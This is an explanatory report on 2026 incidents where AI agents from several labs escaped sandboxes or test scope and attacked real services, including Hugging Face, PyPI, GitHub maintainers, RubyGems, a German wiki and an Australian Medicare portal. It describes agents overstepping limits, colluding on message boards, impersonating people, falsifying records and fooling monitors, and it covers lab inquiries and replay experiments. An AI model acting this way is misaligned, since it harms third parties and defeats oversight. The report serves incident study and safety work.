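OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Their main evidence was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that posted them and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and summarise what it found.

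They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The 1,200 figure closely matches the count from a simple text search for transcripts that mention the board. The 700 figure is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement about what counted as taking part. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined it.

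#### What the agents were after

In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The researchers used a classifier to identify motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

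Most agents gave both reasons, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues also had no time to check the classifications closely. But their account explains why agents kept going after they had the right flags, which OpenAI's first account doesn't. OpenAI largely accepted this explanation in August, when it wrote that assumptions about the grader had kept many agents attacking Hugging Face.

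#### Working for the group

More surprisingly, the inquiry found that agents went to great lengths to help each other. One agent with a large remaining budget, a successor to PHASEONE10841, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing but might teach the rest something about the grader. One coordinating agent told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

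OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. This explanation seems more likely than anything like a planned revolt. The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work, impersonated one another by mistake, and in one case allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step.

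#### Scruples and silence

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they seldom stopped because of it. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to join because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked Modal application, on the grounds that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to extract secrets from the company's servers.

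No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. The search found between three and six that considered it, and some of these wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. None looked for a way to report. Giving agents a clear channel to staff would be an easy precaution, but these results give little reason to expect many would use it.

Some agents also tried to evade monitoring or falsify records of their actions, mostly to get past automatic checks and only rarely to deceive people.

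#### What the inquiry could not settle

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well its staff responded. The history of missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

They could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. They therefore could not do the most useful experiments, which were to replay a run with tasks that could be completed, or with clearer instructions, and see whether the agents still attacked.

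The investigators have fairly complete evidence for the days they did study. On their second visit, they warned that their roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set. The investigators estimate that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

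Wijk and colleagues' interpretation of that evidence is less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was one of the two models in the attack. The researchers caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their conclusions about motive also rely on what agents wrote about themselves. Anthropic later decided that it had trusted this kind of evidence too much in its own cases.

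OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

### Which first accounts changed

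Five days after Hugging Face published its guesses about the attacker's model, OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". This wording suggested that OpenAI planned to release the second model, but on 28 July it clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident.

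That same day, news reports said that the agents had accessed Modal's systems. On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), to clarify that Modal itself was not compromised. The agents had broken into one Modal customer's unprotected application.

The most important change was to the account of what OpenAI had known. Its first statement said that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The team did raise its own alert, but three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and it connected the activity to the breach by comparing credentials with Hugging Face. The statement did not mention the message board, the earlier internet access or the alert of 27 June. Whether or not the statement was also promotion, it made the escape look much more sudden than it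 was.

On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. In August OpenAI presented a more detailed timeline at the Black Hat security conference. Schneier (2026) recommended it to his readers in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, the same day as the outside inquiry's report.

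Estimates of the stolen data also grew. Hugging Face's automatic analysis at first found only a small amount. After staff worked out how the agents had encoded the stolen data, they found about four times as much, according to 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), a Chinese article that relays TechCrunch's reporting.

In September, outside researchers found some of the agents' material still on the public internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they followed chains of shortened web links and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data, including Hugging Face access keys. Hugging Face confirmed that the material was genuine, and said that it had revoked the keys in July and already had copies of the material from its own investigation. But it had not known about these links, which had been open to anyone for more than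 two months.

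## What happened when cyber tests reached the open internet?

OpenAI's agents needed a zero-day to get out of their sandbox and onto the internet. In the tests that Irregular built for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the test machines were online by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access. A few models that were looking for a fictional company's secrets broke into a real organisation instead.

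### An open connection

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one exercise, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They usually check that nobody else is using such a name, but this time they missed a little-known website that already used it.

The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of its fake systems, and in nearly every run the model stayed within those systems. In a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of steps, it targeted the real site. Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Ordinary monitoring tools didn't help much in spotting them, because those tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test.

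It is less clear why the machines were online. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Anthropic also described a misconfiguration, but attributed it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said neither company had known about it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run these "typically internet-enabled" tests. If the source is right, the connection may have been a normal part of the tests, and some developers may have been wrong to write in their prompts that there was none. Either way, someone could have found the connection by checking the machines before the tests began.

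After Google confirmed its cases in September, Irregular said that all four developers' breaches were one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the breaches are therefore mainly about managing a supplier rather than four developers losing control of four models.

That explanation is right about the connection but incomplete. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents arose in a different fictional scenario, so the clash of names explains only some of the break-ins. An open connection also does not explain why a model would use it to attack somebody, which did not happen in most runs.

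Several developers' models probably attacked the same small website. Irregular says that different models targeted it and that a few of its customers were involved. When Claude Opus 4.7 got in, it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Irregular also says the site lacked common security practices, so most leading models would have found it easy to exploit. The break-in is therefore weak evidence of the models' skill.

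### Anthropic's four incidents

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company, found a real website, and attacked it even after writing that it was real. The same thing happened in four separate runs.

Anthropic reported in July that these runs had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its September assessment described more serious behavior. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the site's servers no longer responded.

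Claude Mythos 5 went to greater lengths. In its exercise, a document told the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To buy a phone number, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package.

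PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026.

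The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. After many tests to check whether the internet was real, the model concluded that it was a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed that neighbouring machines on the network belonged to other competitors in the exercise, and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

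Anthropic found the remaining incident in August. It dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command do nothing. It tried to give up seven more times, but also kept looking for ways to finish. It got administrator access to an outside machine, where it harvested credentials and read one person's personal information. It ran until it had used up its token budget.

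Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, and two of the other models had lost their targets. As with the impossible tasks in OpenAI's benchmark, the models left the permitted route after it failed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that the model had broken into a real site with the same name as its fictional target. OpenAI published a short account on 4 August. The model had also found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, but does not say whether the model ever doubted this.

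Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation. A spokesperson said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances" and promised a full retrospective once Meta had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). This left unclear what the model took its target to be and whether it stopped on its own.

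Google's three cases happened in May. In one, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it used credentials it found in a public code repository. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the model had entered websites "it thought were part of the test" (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini retrieved no information, and Sabin writes that it stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

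Google did not announce the cases. It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot criticised Google in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* for keeping quiet for months. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. If Google first learned of the cases from that notice, it kept quiet for about seven weeks. Google says it contacted the affected organisations, and it appears to have considered that enough.

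If Gemini took nothing and stopped promptly, Google had less to announce than Anthropic did, but outsiders cannot check either claim without the transcripts. Anthropic also said in July that its internal model had stopped when it recognised a real company. That was true, but when Anthropic's researchers replayed the run, the model usually kept going.

### How Anthropic changed its reading

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) It argued that the models had received a false description of their surroundings and had then followed the exercise's instructions. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped, whereas the oldest had carried on against a target it had identified as real. But it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

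The company published a much longer assessment on 9 September, in which it judged the models' conduct less reasonable than before. It blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

#### The search

Anthropic's first review used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. That batch contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, so the prospect of an independent review had already improved the company's own review.

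Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude can misjudge transcripts, but it did find the known cases again, which is a reasonable test of its judgement.

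#### Replaying the runs

Anthropic's researchers used a method called resampling to work out why the models had acted as they did. They cut a transcript off at a chosen moment, changed some of the evidence in it, and let the model continue. They did this many times and compared the results with replays of the unaltered transcript. When a replay lasted several steps, a Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses.

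The researchers replayed Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the PyPI plan. Without changes, it wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays. With stronger signs of a real internet, such as genuine-looking certificates, that rose to 88%. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays in both cases. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

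This is fairly strong evidence against the July account. If the model had acted as it did because of a false belief, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior.

Another test is less convincing. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign of bias. Some of it may be, but the model's prompt had also stated that there was no internet access, and a model that trusted the prompt would reasonably have discounted some of the evidence.

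Mythos 5 may also not have been entirely candid. When researchers asked whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words sometimes gave readings like "this is real" while the model was writing that everything was simulated. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

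Opus 4.7 already thought the website was real, so adding a record of the company's long-standing domain registration made no difference. It acted against the site in about two-thirds of replays with or without the record. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. Unprompted, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, but when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

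The researchers replayed the internal model that had stopped, starting from the point where it recognised the company and running up to ten steps each time. It backed off in 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later, since it would have had many more chances, but the episode gives little support to the hope expressed in July that more advanced models behave better.

#### Momentum, and a way out

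The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 of the exercise's limits. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent text in its context, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder.

This bears on Anthropic's advice to state the scope in the prompt. A run can last more than a thousand actions, so an instruction at the beginning will be far back by the time the model might violate it. The test was harsh, though, because the model was already well into its plan when the reminder came. An instruction given at the start might keep the model from forming such a plan.

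The researchers also changed the internal model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four steps. This experiment suggests that letting an agent give up is a more promising precaution than giving it a channel for reporting to staff.

#### A choice made in training

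Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included a few impossible tasks in which the model earned its reward by accepting failure, and the second's did not. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it although it did slightly worse on alignment tests.

Anthropic now says that removing those exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It later trained another version from the same halfway point on a wider set of such exercises. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a ten-point scale where lower is better. The comparison does not show that the missing exercises caused the PyPI attack, but it means that an explanation of the attack should include the training decision as well as the supplier's open connection.

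Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three, as they would almost any hacking exercise. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. Without the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions instead of about 1%.

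METR's role is to check this account independently. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents, gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. An outside check is particularly useful because Anthropic changed its mind so much in six weeks and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

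### Would newer models do the same?

To find out how common this behaviour is, Anthropic built simulations that started from scratch. In one, the model faced a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outside system. Other simulations gave the model ordinary programming work that it could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox.

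| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do far better than Mythos 5, and they do. In the hacking exercise, however, both did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had themselves broken into real systems. Mythos 5 looks like an exceptionally bad model in that column, and the newer ones like a return to roughly the earlier level. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement. (Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the likeliest to try to leave its sandbox, but by its own figures that was Sonnet 4.6.)

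The percentages don't predict how often models will misbehave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their attacks on a fake company therefore don't show whether they would attack a real one, and this problem is hard to design away.

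Still, Anthropic cannot dismiss the results on that ground, because Mythos 5 was just as sure it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Many of its training tasks were simulations, so it may have learned to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not caught this because none of them combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

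### The UK institute's open door

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that its agents could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs.

AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 10 runs. Willison quotes the figure of 19 from the institute's technical paper, while some summaries refer to the 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is far higher than Irregular's 1 in 10,000, but the two are hard to compare because most of AISI's cases came from one connected line of activity, in which later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

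In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people files that it intended them or their AI coding tools to run.

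A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

One agent left messages inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. OpenAI reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The model also created a server, reachable from the internet, with code meant to exploit a flaw in the test network, but the set-up did not work.

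AISI discovered this because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring on the test itself, so a less conspicuous agent might have gone on for longer.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", meaning that a system grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* emphasizes deception. The agent lied to people because lying looked like a way to solve the exercise, so the two readings are compatible. AISI notes that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and that AISI had never before seen a model try social engineering on real people.

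AISI accepts some of the blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable without going out of scope. AISI had also thought that models with safety training didn't need instructions on how to use the internet. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

In the UK case, AISI openly gave its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders. Such attacks evidently don't require a false prompt, though the one at Irregular may have made the other incidents worse. Mistaken belief could still have played a part in the UK case, because AISI cannot say when, or how far, the agents understood that the people were real. In Anthropic's simulation of such cases, Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people using them were bots or actors.

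### Should such tests run online?

AISI and Irregular both defend internet access in tests because real attackers have it. If a test stops a model from looking up a technique or fetching a tool, it may underestimate what the model can do, and the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. Irregular says controlled access is sometimes critical for this reason.

However, the tests put other people at risk. The maintainers on GitHub and the owner of the little-known website had no say in them and gained nothing from them. A developer could reasonably risk damaging its own machines for a more realistic result, but it has no right to risk damaging someone else's.

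AISI says it had once judged the trade-off acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It will now require a positive justification for internet access and restrict what agents can reach. Anthropic is stricter and by default requires its outside testers to seal tests off from everything except the connection to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

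That condition is sensible but hard to meet. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps firms manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the developers took to notice and by the lack of real-time monitoring. Anthropic says that its new monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. But Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like when it built the monitors, and Mythos 5 had already persuaded one of Anthropic's other monitors to agree with it.

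Better preparation could remove some of the need for internet access. AISI's agents sought tools, which a tester can install on the machine in advance or offer through a restricted store. That store has to be secure, and OpenAI's was not. Anthropic therefore asks testers to first have the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet connection, and to instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

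## Which intrusions happened outside cyber tests, and who found them?

Isolating hacking tests does not prevent agents from attacking others during ordinary tasks, such as looking up statistics. In 2026, agents on ordinary tasks took over a German wiki, flooded RubyGems, got into an Australian government portal, bothered Wikipedia's parent organisation and sent visa forms to the US State Department. OpenAI's agents were responsible for the first four, although their role in the RubyGems case is a strong inference that OpenAI has not confirmed. Anthropic's agents sent the visa forms.

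### A message board on a forgotten wiki

DSE Wiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for software developers. People had edited it about 20 times in the past decade. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), agents left most of some 18,000 posts there between 24 May and 2 July.

The agents were taking a timed quiz, usually with five questions, which they had to answer from the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes with no hint of what was coming. After that it had about a minute per question. An agent that could read other agents' answers had an advantage.

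OpenAI let these agents read the web but blocked the kinds of request that normally change a website. Some very old wiki software, however, accepts edits through ordinary requests to view a page, and the agents looked for sites that used it. Willison thinks OpenAI was naive to assume that requests to view a page could never change a site.

At first the agents posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they began writing to each other and made about 13,000 edits in the following week. They pooled answers and tried to predict future questions by working out how the test generated its random numbers. One agent posted a way round the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators and tried to exploit flaws in its software.

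The known harm was small and fell mainly on whoever had to clean up. A moderator started removing the posts on 2 June. By 19 June an agent had noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so it made a backup with a name starting with ZZZ.

Whether all of this amounts to a break-in is debatable, because the wiki let anyone edit. The agents clearly went beyond what a visitor may do when they impersonated moderators and probed for flaws. But most of the posts were closer to vandalism, and the main restriction the agents broke was one set by OpenAI.

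Public message boards carry another risk. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that left each other instructions in a shared package store, like the ones inside OpenAI. Green argued that an agent that passes on instructions and an agent that obeys them are the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. On a public wiki, a stranger could have posted instructions too.

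### How outsiders traced the agents

After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues wondered whether agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, what kinds of software a program could alter just by requesting a page. Its list included early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second one it named was UseModWiki, which the agents had used.

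This may partly explain how so many agents ended up at one obscure site, which puzzled Willison. He suggested that training had taught later agents where to go. But a model from another company came up with the same software when asked, so general knowledge could explain why the agents chose that software, though not why they chose this particular wiki.

OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. Before that, the agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone can type a company's name. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, though so do thousands of other businesses. The wiki also publicly logs its visitors' internet addresses. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped the next day,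 apart from a brief return in July.

The researchers could read what the agents posted but not their private reasoning, and they don't know whether the quiz was part of training or testing. They believe these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. One reason, according to Fortune (2026), is that these agents had permission to browse the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had to escape a sandbox first.

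Other volunteers quickly joined the search. Fortune reported on 9 September that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the number of sites with likely activity at 14 or more, though much of the activity was unconfirmed. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, two Polish tech workers' personal sites and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman contacted the owners of such sites but got no reply. The evidence for these sites is weaker than for the German wiki, the only one OpenAI had acknowledged at that point.

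### What OpenAI knew in June

On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. If the visitors were employees, some people at the company had already seen its agents use an outside site to get round their restrictions, though the on-call staff may not have been among them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026). He writes that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, decided not to tell the public, and excluded it from the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. The visits support the first claim. The period that OpenAI let the investigators examine began on 26 June, four days after most of the wiki activity ended. OpenAI may have excluded the wiki deliberately, or it may have set the limits to fit a different incident. Either way, the investigators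 missed relevant evidence, because the wiki shows agents colluding on a task unrelated to hacking.

Reuters reported on 4 September, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison calls this denial narrow, and it is, because it doesn't cover resistance from anyone else or explain why OpenAI kept quiet. OpenAI also said it was still reviewing the incident, according to CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board*.

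### RubyGems: a harmless task, a real attack

Many of the packages in an attack on a software package library fetched public documents from the websites of UK local councils, which suggests something more mundane than a hacking exercise that went astray. In a code comment, one agent described its code as a "malicious crawler" for January 2026 documents from Southwark, a London borough. In May, security firms were baffled that an attacker would go to such trouble for public information.

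The behaviour makes more sense if the agents had a research task and a restricted connection, as in the wiki incident. RubyDoc.info, a separate site, automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. The agents uploaded packages that made its servers run code that fetched the council pages. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the tasks were benign. On this evidence, the case belongs with the web-research incidents, not the cyber tests.

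Although their task was benign, the agents got round RubyGems' email checks to open large numbers of accounts. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents also tried to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let a program act on a user's behalf, through a flaw that nobody had yet reported. The researchers don't know whether any theft succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently.

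RubyGems closed registration to new users on 12 May and reopened it on 16 May. Existing users could still install and publish packages, and the agents did not compromise any existing package, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. The confirmed harm is four days without new accounts and a lot of work for the library's maintainers. The possible theft of keys is more serious and remains unresolved.

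#### How sure is the link to OpenAI?

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, first noticed that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues worked only from the public packages and conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. An AI-text detector classified the packages they tested as entirely AI-written, but the researchers say this doesn't show whose AI wrote them.

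The overlap with the wiki is better evidence than the names, and Willison also finds it more convincing. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that agents that returned to RubyGems in June sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. To fake this, a hoaxer would have had to know about an obscure wiki that nobody had yet written about.

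However, the 49 files connect the wiki to the 83 packages of 18 June, while the flood that shut down registration came in May. The evidence linking the May agents to the wiki agents is still good, but less direct. The May agents sought different files, mostly from UK councils, but the files were of a similar kind. Their methods were also similar, including heavy use of the same web-reading service, which 1,397 packages mention.

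The size of the attack is also uncertain. Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. Mend, a security company that took part in the response, describes tens of thousands of packages pushed by thousands of accounts in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. If Mend is right, the researchers' evidence covers only a fraction of the packages, and someone else could have been responsible for some of the rest.

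Some coverage presented the researchers' conclusion with more certainty than they had. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, wrote that the researchers "confirm" that OpenAI's agents uploaded the packages, but the researchers had written that they believed this. OpenAI was still investigating four days after the researchers' report came out, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

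### The Medicare statistics portal

The clearest break-in by an agent on an ordinary task happened on 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get data from the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The service blocked it repeatedly. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page records that the agent reportedly bypassed the blocks, entered areas closed to the public, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. As far as Australian officials know, the agent did not access anyone's personal Medicare information.

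The agent in the Medicare case took less than the ones at Hugging Face, but its conduct is harder to excuse. In several of the cyber tests, developers could say that the model had mistaken a real company for a fictional target. The Medicare case had no fictional target, and the agent kept going after a series of blocks, which is a fairly plain sign that a visitor should stop.

OpenAI notified the Australian government. By 6 October the case was public, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had described the company's response in a report from the Australian parliament that Willison quotes. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could immediately stop training if models used the internet in forbidden ways. This suggests that the agent was in training at the time, which would make the case another example of developers giving unfinished models access to other people's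 websites.

Agents uploaded the 83 later packages to RubyGems on the same day, during the German wiki's busiest week. These incidents may all have been part of one programme of web-research tasks, though the dates alone can't prove it.

### Wikimedia and the visa forms

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its records after the German wiki became news. In October it confirmed that OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites. They had edited its wikis, including pages set aside for practice edits, and tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool. Wikimedia also reported heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to its database of facts.

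The practice-page edits appear to have begun on 12 May, a day after similar test edits on another wiki. Willison guesses that the same agents, or similar ones, were responsible. Most of this activity was a nuisance rather than an intrusion, since Wikimedia invites the public to edit its pages and query its data. The exception is the attempts on the note-taking tool, which failed.

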